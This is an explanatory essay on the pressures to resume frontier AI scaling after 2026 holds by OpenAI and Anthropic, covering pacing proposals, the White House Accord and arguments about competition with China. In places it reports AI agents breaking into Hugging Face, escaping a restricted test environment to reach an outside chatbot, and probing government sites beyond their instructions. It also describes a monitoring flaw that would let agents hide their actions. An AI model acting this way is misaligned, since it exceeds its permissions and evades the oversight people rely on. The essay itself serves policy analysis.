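# Commercial and political pressure at home to resume frontier AI scaling

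## What a hold on frontier AI is, and who could end it

A hold on frontier AI is a period in which a developer or a country refrains from building or using AI above a set level of capability. Pauses, delays and caps all count. In the second half of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, each held back some of their most advanced work, and the heads of both asked the rest of the industry to slow down too. Most of these holds lasted days or weeks, and each left much of the company's work running. A longer hold would be harder to maintain, because investors would be waiting for returns and security officials would be watching China. Employees, legislators and voters would also have views, and some would favour continuing the hold.

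A *frontier model* is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. That level changes, so a hold on "the most capable models" covers different systems from one year to the next. *Scaling* means making models more capable by adding computing power, data, training or better methods. A developer could therefore scale without buying more chips, by finding better ways to train on the ones it had. *Resumption* is the decision to end a hold and return to building more capable models. A *moratorium* is a declared suspension of an activity, with or without an end date or legal force.

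### Training, internal use and release

A developer can hold back at several stages, and stopping at one may have little effect on the others. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. The model then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts. Well before public release, the company's staff and software agents run the model to test it, write code and do research. Release to customers is the last stage.

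In the middle stage, a company that keeps a finished model from the public can still use it to help build the model's successor, and this is now a large part of how AI advances. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been improving "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. This process, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, is called recursive self-improvement. If he is right about the cause, a hold on release alone would not restrict the main source of new capability.

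Whether a hold applies to training or release also affects who feels its effects and how soon. Customers and investors notice at once when a company withholds a product, but a company that delays training can keep selling its existing models for months before the lack of a new one becomes apparent.

*Pacing*, a looser idea than a hold, means slowing the growth of capability without stopping it. OpenAI used the word in the title of a post of 18 August 2026, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, and Amodei's essay made it a slogan the following month. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to align their models (to make the models' behaviour match what people intend) and to safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. That autumn, OpenAI's policy paper *Democratic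 governance of frontier AI, part II* gave the term a more political meaning, with collective action among developers alongside government measures to change their incentives. A company that is pacing has never stopped, so it can return to full speed by letting the waits get shorter, without any single decision that marks the return.

### Who has the power to end one

A hold can rest on one firm's choice, an agreement among firms, a law or a treaty. These differ mostly in how many people have to change their minds before the hold ends.

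When a single company has chosen to stop, its chief executive can end the hold by telling staff to resume. The board of directors can overrule or dismiss the chief executive, and the board answers to whoever elects or appoints its members. No one outside the company has to agree. Every actual hold in 2026 was this kind of voluntary stop by one company.

An agreement among firms is weaker than it looks because any signatory can leave without persuading the others. If one large developer left, the rest would have less reason to stay. A court could also end the agreement, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree about how much to produce and when. Amodei conceded that some forms of coordination useful for pacing are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

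A hold imposed by law takes the decision to resume scaling away from the companies. In the United States, Congress can repeal or amend the law with the president's signature, or with a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto. Even without a repeal, a president can appoint officials who enforce the law lightly, courts can strike it down, and opponents can block its renewal if it has an expiry date. A hold that rested on an executive order would be much easier to undo, since the same president or the next one could revoke it alone.

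A treaty binds governments, which must then restrict their own companies. American presidents have withdrawn from treaties without a Senate vote, as George W. Bush did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Congress cannot easily force a president to stay in a treaty, but it can pass a law that keeps the domestic restrictions in place. The other country can also end the treaty by leaving or cheating.

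The more durable arrangements also take longest to create, so a country that is suddenly alarmed will probably get a company's voluntary hold first and anything firmer much later. The person with formal power matters less than this list suggests, because people who want a restart can try to persuade a chief executive or a president and, if that fails, try to replace them.

### OpenAI's pauses

The measures of 2026 fell at different stages of development, and several of them stopped nothing at all.

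| Measure | Date | Training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | Announced 25 September; restart on 1 October | Stop for the most capable models | Stop to evaluation and to runs in which models use tools | No change to ChatGPT or to developers' access |
| White House Accord | 29 September | Monitoring and audits, no stop | No stop | Monitoring and audits, no stop |
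| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Commitment in September | Outside scrutiny, no stop | Outside scrutiny, no stop | No stop |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | From November to January | At least six weeks' delay for the next model | No change | Later arrival of that model |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Announcement on 30 November | No direct stop | 14-day wait before capabilities research | No change |
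| Anthropic's release pause | Announcement on 30 November | No change | No change | Pause in general release of new advanced models |
| OpenAI's shared limits | Proposal of 30 November | A future ceiling, level not set | Not specified | Not specified |

OpenAI's caution dates from July 2026, when AI agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI halted development for a time after the attack became public. On 7 August, according to *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026), the company said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its coming model, Astra, and was pausing work and slowing the model down. By 18 August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) was describing a pause in frontier training and a shift of resources to safety.

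On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold in the company's Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for classifying dangerous capabilities. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. This finding led to a demand for stronger safeguards. Under rules of this type, a company manages even a confirmed danger on the way to release, and a hold lasts only until the safeguards are built.

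The pause OpenAI announced on Friday 25 September was the clearest case of the year, because the company said what had stopped and on what condition it would restart. According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper 北京商报, OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and tool-using runs of its newest generation of models. ChatGPT and the paid service through which other developers use OpenAI's models carried on as normal.

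An agent in a restricted test environment had found a gap in the network controls and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI said this was less serious than what had happened before. 北京商报 dates the escape to 20 September, while KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a short Reuters item, gives 2 September. The later date fits better with an announcement on 25 September.

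OpenAI paused training of its latest models hours after disclosing a review of several summer incidents in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Condon counted it as the second halt in three months. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, and expected to have to "hit pause" again.

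OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October, six days after the announcement, and the public found out on 23 October. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that before the restart, the company barred internet access during frontier training and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. According to KSL, the company resumed reinforcement learning and running frontier models internally; KSL's report doesn't mention pretraining.

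These grounds are more specific than a general assurance, but OpenAI both set the condition and decided that it had met it. The day before the company announced the restart, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that assess AI safety, published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. Reuters reported that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

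Altman and Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, later wrote that the six-day pause had come "at a real competitive cost". Six days seems short in a field where companies plan years ahead, but OpenAI also said it would abandon the training run in which the escape happened and start a new one with more work on alignment. Outsiders cannot judge their claim because the amount of computing time lost is not public.

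### The White House Accord

OpenAI's training was still at a standstill when its president, Greg Brockman, went to the White House to sign a safety agreement. President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company leaders as Brockman, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and on the same day he ordered federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence". The title therefore doesn't mean that the accord covers only machines smarter than people.

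The signatories agreed that companies building frontier models should have four layers of control. In the first, internal controls track a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including the risk that it could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, or break into computer systems itself. In the second, a separate internal team checks that those controls work. In the third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. In the fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems reported.

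None of these layers, as Mascellino describes them, includes a capability level at which training must stop. The accord's only provision on training and deployment is that someone should monitor both. Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, confirms that it creates no legally binding rules. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. The signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and they promised to meet regularly to agree on standards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, read the terms as, in effect, an instruction to press ahead.

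That reading seems fair, but the board committee could matter to a future hold. Directors usually learn about a model's dangers from the chief executive, who also answers for the company's sales. A committee that heard directly from the auditors would have better grounds for insisting on a hold or refusing to end one. It is unclear whether any board would use the information that way.

### Anthropic's delay and its waiting period

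Amodei had set out his own plan earlier in September. He cited the speed of recent progress and the Hugging Face incident as reasons, and argued that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it. The plan has three steps, which don't have to come strictly in order.

The first step is embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors who work inside a company with access similar to that of its employees. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both its training process and the finished models. Amodei cites a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes sit among a bank's staff. Anthropic committed to this step whatever others did. The second is coordination among companies in democratic countries on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The third is coordination between democratic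 and authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, taking into account how hard it is to verify compliance.

Calls for a pause go back to 2023, but Amodei thinks they made little sense then because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from such weak models. He now believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The steps Anthropic has taken alone are small by comparison. 北京商报 reported that by late September the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, frozen the settings of some reinforcement-learning environments and paused non-essential training.

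On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Landymore 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). The delay was mainly to improve the security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and the quality of its alignment. No incident had prompted the decision. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes the aim of holding the company "to a higher standard of safety". Anthropic would wait longer if it had to, and over 100 staff were moving to safety work (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

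Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", arguing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is partly right, since a six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. But it is still a postponement with a target date, and the person who set the date can move it earlier or later.

Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it internally for research meant to make future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the wait as experimental, and as a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The size of the slowdown depends on how long each model generation takes. If new models came every three months and the wait added a full 14 days to each cycle, a cycle would take about 15 per cent longer. In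 practice the delay would be shorter, since researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime.

Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Together, the November measures affected training, internal use and release, though each only slightly. No other company's measures that year covered all three.

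None of this supports a full stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) repeated that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were the danger that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, the benefits that people would lose, and his belief that companies can build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever believed otherwise. The essay also outlines a federal law for frontier AI that includes pacing as one of its principles.

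### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

Hours later OpenAI published a proposal of its own. It had been in preparation for at least a week: on 22 November Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had called for "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until they understood their models better and had stronger tools for watching them. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, explains the yardstick he suggested, which is perplexity, a score for how well a model guesses the next piece of text. A better guesser gets a lower score. OpenAI's own models have gone from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest. (In its textbook form perplexity cannot fall below 1, so these figures are presumably on a logarithmic scale.)

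Altman and Brockman drew two principles from this. First, there should be limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people, and these limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. Second, a developer should have to show that it has adequate safeguards before it passes each threshold. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI argues that the rules have to be shared because a cautious company that acts alone falls behind.

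The proposal did not stop any training, internal use or release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that it has no figure for the first limit, no one to check compliance and no penalty for a company that ignores the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the post, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is about right as a description of what OpenAI had bound itself to by the end of November, but it is too harsh on the idea itself, because a limit that rises only on proof of safety would still restrain a developer, provided that someone else judged the proof.

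In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the two executives write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. In the post's opening, they also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". They look at AI development through commercial, national and human lenses. Under the first two, they write that competition drives progress and that countries have a growing stake in the most capable systems. Commercial competition and national interest are also the most likely sources of pressure to end a hold.

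### A simple rule for when a hold ends

The pressures are easier to keep apart with a rule. What follows is an illustration with invented numbers; nobody has measured any of these quantities. Suppose that a decision-maker resumes when

C + R > S

where C is the cost of holding at home (lost revenue, departing staff, hostile legislators), R is the gain that this person fears rivals will make in the meantime, and S is the safety benefit of holding as this person sees it. Begin with a hold that looks secure and change one thing at a time.

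| Situation | C | R | S | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | 2 | 8 | 5 is less than 8 | Hold continues |
| Investors lose patience | 7 | 2 | 8 | 9 is more than 8 | Resumption |
| A rival seems to be catching up | 3 | 6 | 8 | 9 is more than 8 | Resumption |
| Alarm fades | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 is more than 4 | Resumption |
| A little of everything | 4 | 3 | 6 | 7 is more than 6 | Resumption |

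The case in the last row is probably the most realistic. It is also probably the hardest to explain afterwards, because no single change would have been enough to cause the restart. A chief executive could truthfully blame the competition and an investor could truthfully claim some credit, but each explanation would leave out most of the causes.

Scaling can resume without any triggering event. Suppose the domestic cost starts at 1 and rises by 1 each month as contracts fall due, the fear of rivals stays at 2, and the safety benefit starts at 9 and falls by 1 each month as researchers finish the most useful work. After t months, the cost and fear add up to 3 + t, and the benefit is 9 − t. These are equal at three months, after which the decision-maker wants to resume.

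S can fall because engineers have built the missing safeguards and further waiting would gain little, as OpenAI said had happened by 1 October. It can also fall because people have stopped worrying, even though the danger hasn't changed. The rule gives the same result in both cases, and they can be hard to tell apart from outside, so it matters whether anyone independent has checked the safeguards.

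OpenAI's case for shared limits rests on the claim that they lower R, the likely gain to a developer's rivals. A developer with C at 3 and S at 8 that estimates R at 6 will not hold alone, because C and R add up to 9, which is more than S. If it trusts its rivals to hold as well, R might drop to 1, bringing the total to 4, well below S. An agreement that nobody checks lowers R only while each company believes what the others tell it.

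The terms also affect one another. Security officials who fear a foreign rival will add to the domestic pressure to end a hold by lobbying against it. If rivals carry on building dangerous systems, one company's restraint improves safety less than it would if everyone held back, so S shrinks. Different people in the same organisation will also put different numbers into the rule, so a hold can survive a chief executive who wants to resume if the board does not, and it can end without anyone changing their mind if the board appoints somebody new.

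### Agreements abroad and support at home

A leader who negotiates a treaty has to bargain with foreign governments while also winning enough support at home, from legislators, interest groups and voters, for the deal to take effect and last. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described this as a two-level game. He called the set of agreements that could win this support at home a country's *win-set*. Two countries can make a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

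He also distinguished two ways of breaking a promise. In voluntary defection, a government breaks an agreement because it prefers the benefits of cheating. In involuntary defection, a leader means to keep the agreement but cannot, because support at home was missing from the start or has since been lost. Foreign partners often cannot tell which they are facing, and they have reason to be wary of both. Under a hold on AI, China would trust an American president's sincere promise less if Chinese officials expected Congress or the next president to undo it. American officials would likewise trust a Chinese promise less if they expected opinion inside the Chinese leadership to shift.

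A president with a small win-set may get better terms in a negotiation by truthfully saying that Congress will accept nothing stronger. But if both sides are this constrained, there may be no agreement that both can accept.

The events of late September 2026 show the two levels. Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and agreed to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety. Amodei later praised the White House for steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Trump then told reporters outside the White House that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". A hold would cost American companies a great deal, while sharing information costs them little and few people at home would object to it.

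Trump may simply have been giving his own opinion, so the remark does not prove that domestic pressure constrained him. Condon reports that he believes the fears about AI are overblown, and he justified his position by America's lead over China, which he intended to keep. A president with those views has little reason to agree to a hold, whatever Congress would accept.

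## Four views of what would end a hold

Trump objected to slowing down because the United States was ahead of China and meant to stay there. Others in the debate of autumn 2026 gave different accounts of why a hold would fail or how it might last. Critics of the AI companies think that competition for revenue wears down any restraint a company can drop at will. Several politicians and defence analysts argue that China will not stop, so a hold at home should be short or not happen at all. Dario Amodei believes that a careful company can slow down and still prosper. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, wants a full pause and a deal with China.

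These arguments concern different terms of the rule C + R > S. People who blame revenue expect C, the cost of holding, to rise until the company gives in. People who fear China think R, the gain to rivals, is too large to begin with. Amodei thinks good practice can keep C down, and the AI Futures Project would use a treaty to reduce R. The positions overlap, and Amodei wants a federal law as well as a good example.

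### Competition for revenue

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised a public protest against the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to be the first to build it. It also says the company has used its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while quietly weakening its safety pledges, and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

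*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports the organisers' more specific charges that Anthropic presented recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, in February dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, warned of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

The charges fit a general argument about any company in Anthropic's position:

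1. A frontier developer needs investors' money and customers' spending to keep up with its rivals.
2. Holding back costs it some of both, and rivals pick up much of what it loses.
3. A company that made a promise on its own can withdraw it on its own.
4. So voluntary restraint gives way sooner or later, and only rules that bind every developer can last.

The statement doesn't call for binding rules, and some of its signatories would probably oppose them. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, signed alongside Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause since 2023. The statement also criticises Anthropic for lobbying for "self-serving regulation", a complaint that people can share whether they want more regulation or less. The breadth of the coalition is therefore evidence of wide distrust of Anthropic's promises,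 but little evidence of what should replace them.

It didn't noticeably hurt the share sale either. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November. By then Anthropic had raised over $81 billion in the largest IPO on record, at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), a scholar of technology and politics, argues for compulsion. He accepts that Amodei means what he writes. But Anthropic was winning the race, had told investors about a possible market of $30 trillion, and was preparing to sell its shares. Karpf observes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public", and expects him to revise his proposals whenever they hinder the company.

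Karpf's main example is embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, but Karpf replies that supervisors are in the banks only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic was advertising entry-level jobs at around $400,000. Karpf argues that an evaluator working in the same office for a fifth of that would eventually apply for one of those jobs, while an evaluator paid the same would owe the salary to people with a stake in Anthropic. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

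The point about pay is strong, but it also applies to government. Bank supervisors earn less than bankers, and some later work for banks. A legal mandate would let evaluators stay when the company wanted them gone, but they might still be tempted to take a job at the company.

OpenAI's leaders make a related complaint. Altman and Brockman see competition as a benefit, partly because it gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power, but they want every developer to accept the same limits. Part of their difficulty is that OpenAI currently accepts the disadvantages of a pause without knowing whether anyone else will do the same. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of their post, explains that if all developers applied the same rules, each could decide when to stop with a clearer idea of what its rivals had to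 do.

Whether companies need penalties or only information depends on what they want, as a small example from game theory shows. Two companies each choose to hold or to race. The numbers are invented payoffs to the company making the choice.

| Its choice | Rival holds | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 5 | 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival holds, racing brings 5 instead of 3, and if the rival races, racing brings 1 instead of 0. Each company races whatever it expects the other to do, so information about the rival doesn't change its choice, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. A fine of 3 for racing lowers the payoffs in the bottom row to 2 and −2, which makes holding the better choice in both columns.

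Now suppose each company cares more about safety, so that a hold by both is worth 6 to each. If the rival holds, holding is better (6 against 5), and if the rival races, racing is still better (1 against 0). A company that puts the chance of its rival holding at *p* expects 6*p* from holding and 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 4*p* + 1, from racing, so it will hold if *p* is more than one half. Trustworthy inspection could then be enough without any fine, because each company would keep its promise to hold once it was confident that the other would too.

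Altman and Brockman describe something like the second case, while Karpf thinks the companies are in the first. Companies in a prisoner's dilemma have a good reason to talk as if they were in the other case, so their public statements can't show which view is right.

### A rival that will not stop

House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 15 September that the United States could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its edge to China. He added that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the companies to be accountable for what they built but also stressed staying ahead of China. Qi (2026) cites Reuters reports for both men's remarks in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*.

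Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, sets out the reasoning he often hears when he talks to people about AI safety:

1. America must slow down before it builds a machine intelligence that escapes human control.
2. It cannot slow down unless China does.
3. China will not slow down.
4. Therefore America cannot slow down.

Anyone who accepts this argument admits that the danger is real. The conclusion depends on the third step, a claim about China. Thompson, a journalist, noticed that many people around the industry defended America's AI strategy after saying that they were not experts on China. He interviewed a dozen China experts. The second step is also vaguer than it looks, because a country with a several-month lead can slow down by a few months and still be ahead.

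A fuller version comes from Chris Brose, the president of the defence technology company Anduril and a former staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee, whom Thiessen (2026) quotes in *The AI danger that matters most?*, a *Washington Post* column. If the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles during the Cold War, the United States could have caught up by building missiles faster. Brose thinks AI is different because better AI helps to build better AI. A country that falls behind has worse tools than its rival for building the next one, and he fears that "it's impossible for you to ever catch up". He wants America to be as careful as it can be without slowing down.

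Anduril sells AI-driven weapons and would gain from such a policy, but the argument still needs an answer. Suppose that Chinese developers follow the same path as American ones, six months behind. If capability (on some agreed scale) doubles every six months, American models are always twice as capable. If AI speeds up research until capability doubles every three months, the same six-month lag makes them four times as capable. If America then held for six months while China carried on, it would lose its lead.

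That much supports Brose, but the loss would be permanent only if the country that had fallen behind also couldn't copy, buy or steal what the leader had found. In AI, followers have usually been able to learn much from leaders' publications and products. Brose and Amodei both start from the fact that AI has begun to build better AI, but Amodei sees this as a reason to slow down. If both are right, a government has to decide whether it fears losing control of AI more than losing its lead.

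Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, weighs those two risks for Forethought, a research organisation. He assumes that pacing makes sense for safety and asks whether the United States can do it and stay ahead of China. He thinks it can, because its main advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. That lead is worth several years, while the lead in research is worth a few months. He would slow frontier research, for example by capping the computing power that companies use for it, and let them go on deploying AI. The country could then lose some of its research lead and still run far more AI than China. The argument gets weaker if China obtains many more chips, or if a better model turns out to be worth more than a great many copies of an older one.

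Some conservatives also think slowing down is possible. The American Enterprise Institute's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) makes a slowdown conditional on reciprocal restraint by China. This differs greatly from Johnson's position, although both start from the aim of staying ahead.

David Sacks, the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and now chair of the president's council of science advisers, opposes government involvement for a different reason. He thinks the threat of lawsuits and market pressure already discipline Anthropic and OpenAI. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports his September reply to Amodei and Altman. Sacks wrote that their two companies were the frontier, so the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it", and that they needed no regulatory framework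 first. He rejected an antitrust exemption, which he thought would let them "form a cartel", and an approval process that would take precedence over product liability.

Sacks has also called Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly, ahead of everyone else in market share, revenue growth and capability. In an interview summarised by the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 in *AI巨头喊放慢，是在跟美国政府讨价还价*, he argued that companies have a basic duty to make their products safe and reliable, and should not use that duty to bargain with the government for exemptions.

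He is right to be somewhat suspicious of the motives behind a promise to be careful only in return for legal protection, especially when it comes from two dominant companies. But letting each company slow down alone doesn't address the problem that Altman and Brockman describe. If their companies really are in a prisoner's dilemma, each is already free to slow down but will not do so alone.

Product liability is a more serious proposal, because it could make racing expensive. From 9 December, European Union rules will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person won't need to prove negligence. Amodei wants to keep liability but doesn't think it is enough, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees. A court can make a company pay only after the damage has happened, and a company can't pay more than it owns. A developer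 that judged the worst accidents only by what it would have to pay in court would therefore take too many risks.

Sacks would accept a voluntary hold at Anthropic or OpenAI but not a moratorium imposed by law, a distinction Johnson does not make. If a hold at home were as dangerous as Brose believes, a voluntary one would be just as dangerous.

### The race to the top

Amodei's answer to commercial pressure is to make companies compete on safety. He has called this strategy a "race to the top" since long before the pacing essays, and in the second of them he explains how it is supposed to work. Other companies can adopt safety techniques that a careful company publishes. Its practices attract good staff, and rivals copy them to compete for the same people. Detailed public analyses of risk help outsiders judge the whole industry.

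Amodei's best example is recruitment. He writes that Anthropic has hired many people who came because of some responsible practice, and that he asks each one who accepts to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done this, he reports, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He has sometimes seen a similar effect with customers and the press. He compares this effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand, because it works without anyone directing it and people tend to underestimate it.

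A hold could work the same way. Suppose a company delays a model by six weeks and loses some sales. It recovers part of the loss if the delay helps it hire better researchers and if business customers prefer a supplier with fewer accidents. If its rivals then feel they must match the delay, it also falls less far behind them. Both C and R would fall, and the company could hold for longer than its critics expect. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or a substantial part of its lead, for its mission.

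He acknowledges that the main difficulty is that the race to the top works best for the leading company, which has more power to pull others along, but being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. The strategy still works for a company that is behind, though less strongly. This makes it hard to use the strategy to support a long hold, because the hold uses up the lead that gave the company's example its force.

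The spread of outside evaluation is some evidence for his view. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in mid-September, and the White House Accord extended a similar idea to other companies by the end of the month. Trump's part in the accord makes it hard to say how much market pressure contributed. Giving evaluators access also costs a company far less than a delay.

Amodei would like a qualified agency to enforce a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which it could extend, before a significantly more capable model can help to improve its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own. The difference roughly indicates how much more delay he thinks a law could achieve than a company acting alone.

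Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, raises a more basic objection. By Amodei's own account, Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence so that it can lead on safety, and it pulls its rivals along in both. Mowshowitz thinks this might be worthwhile if Anthropic's safety practices were good enough, but he considers them badly inadequate. He adds that if the strategy works from second place, as Amodei concedes, Anthropic has less reason to be first. He also has a minor worry about the hiring story. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise practices they don't much care about, which would give its rivals a false idea of what recruits value.

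Amodei expects export controls, which keep advanced chips from China, to provide some of the room for slowing down. He thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, so the pace he has in mind doesn't require China's agreement. The AI Futures Project disagrees with him most on this point.

### A full pause and a deal with China

Eli Lifland set out the group's response in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) on 1 December, the day after Amodei's second essay appeared. Lifland welcomes the essay as a step in the right direction but rejects its central assumption, that a slowdown within the United States could make the risks very small. The group does not believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI. It thinks making the risk very small would take many years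 of slower progress. America's lead over China is nowhere near that long, so China would probably have to slow down as well.

From this Lifland draws a plan with a fallback:

- Pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show Chinese leaders that the United States is serious.
- Try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown.
- Resume only if the negotiations fail and the Chinese Communist Party seems determined to race to superintelligence whatever happens.
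- In that case, develop AI as slowly as is possible without losing to China, and look for ways to slow China down.

The pause would cover research, including the internal use of models to improve other models, which goes much further than stopping training or release. Lifland's estimates show why the group cares about including research. In the group's forecasting model, a six-week delay to pretraining, with research continuing, postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. If a company instead waited 14 days before using each new model for research, throughout the period of rapid progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

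The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants from the government would postpone the first of those milestones by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. That estimate generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. All these figures are medians with a wide spread, from a model built by people who already favoured a longer pause. But the order of the results makes sense even if the exact numbers are wrong, because researchers waiting for one training run can use the time to improve the next.

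An American pause might weaken the American position in negotiations with China. If the United States paused and China did not, each month of talks would narrow the American lead, giving Chinese negotiators a reason to delay. The threat to resume is meant to prevent this, but it works only if they believe it. They might also misread the pause as an attempt to contain China. The Chinese experts in Qi's article describe the American calls to slow down and the calls to press on as two forms of the same containment effort.

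The fallback also leaves a lot to judgement, because somebody in Washington would have to decide when the talks had failed. Officials who had opposed the pause from the start would want to declare failure early.

The plan also needs enough political support in the US to survive for years. Several events in 2026 suggested that such support could grow. In July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI down if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). On 9 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced that he had left Anthropic because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk in the days that followed, fed by the chief executives' own calls for a slowdown.

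Supporters of restrictions on AI also had organised funding. Chris Hyams, a former chief executive of the job site Indeed, sits on the board of Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC (a campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited sums) that supports such restrictions. His *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism* (2026) urges the United States and China to make AI safety a shared priority.

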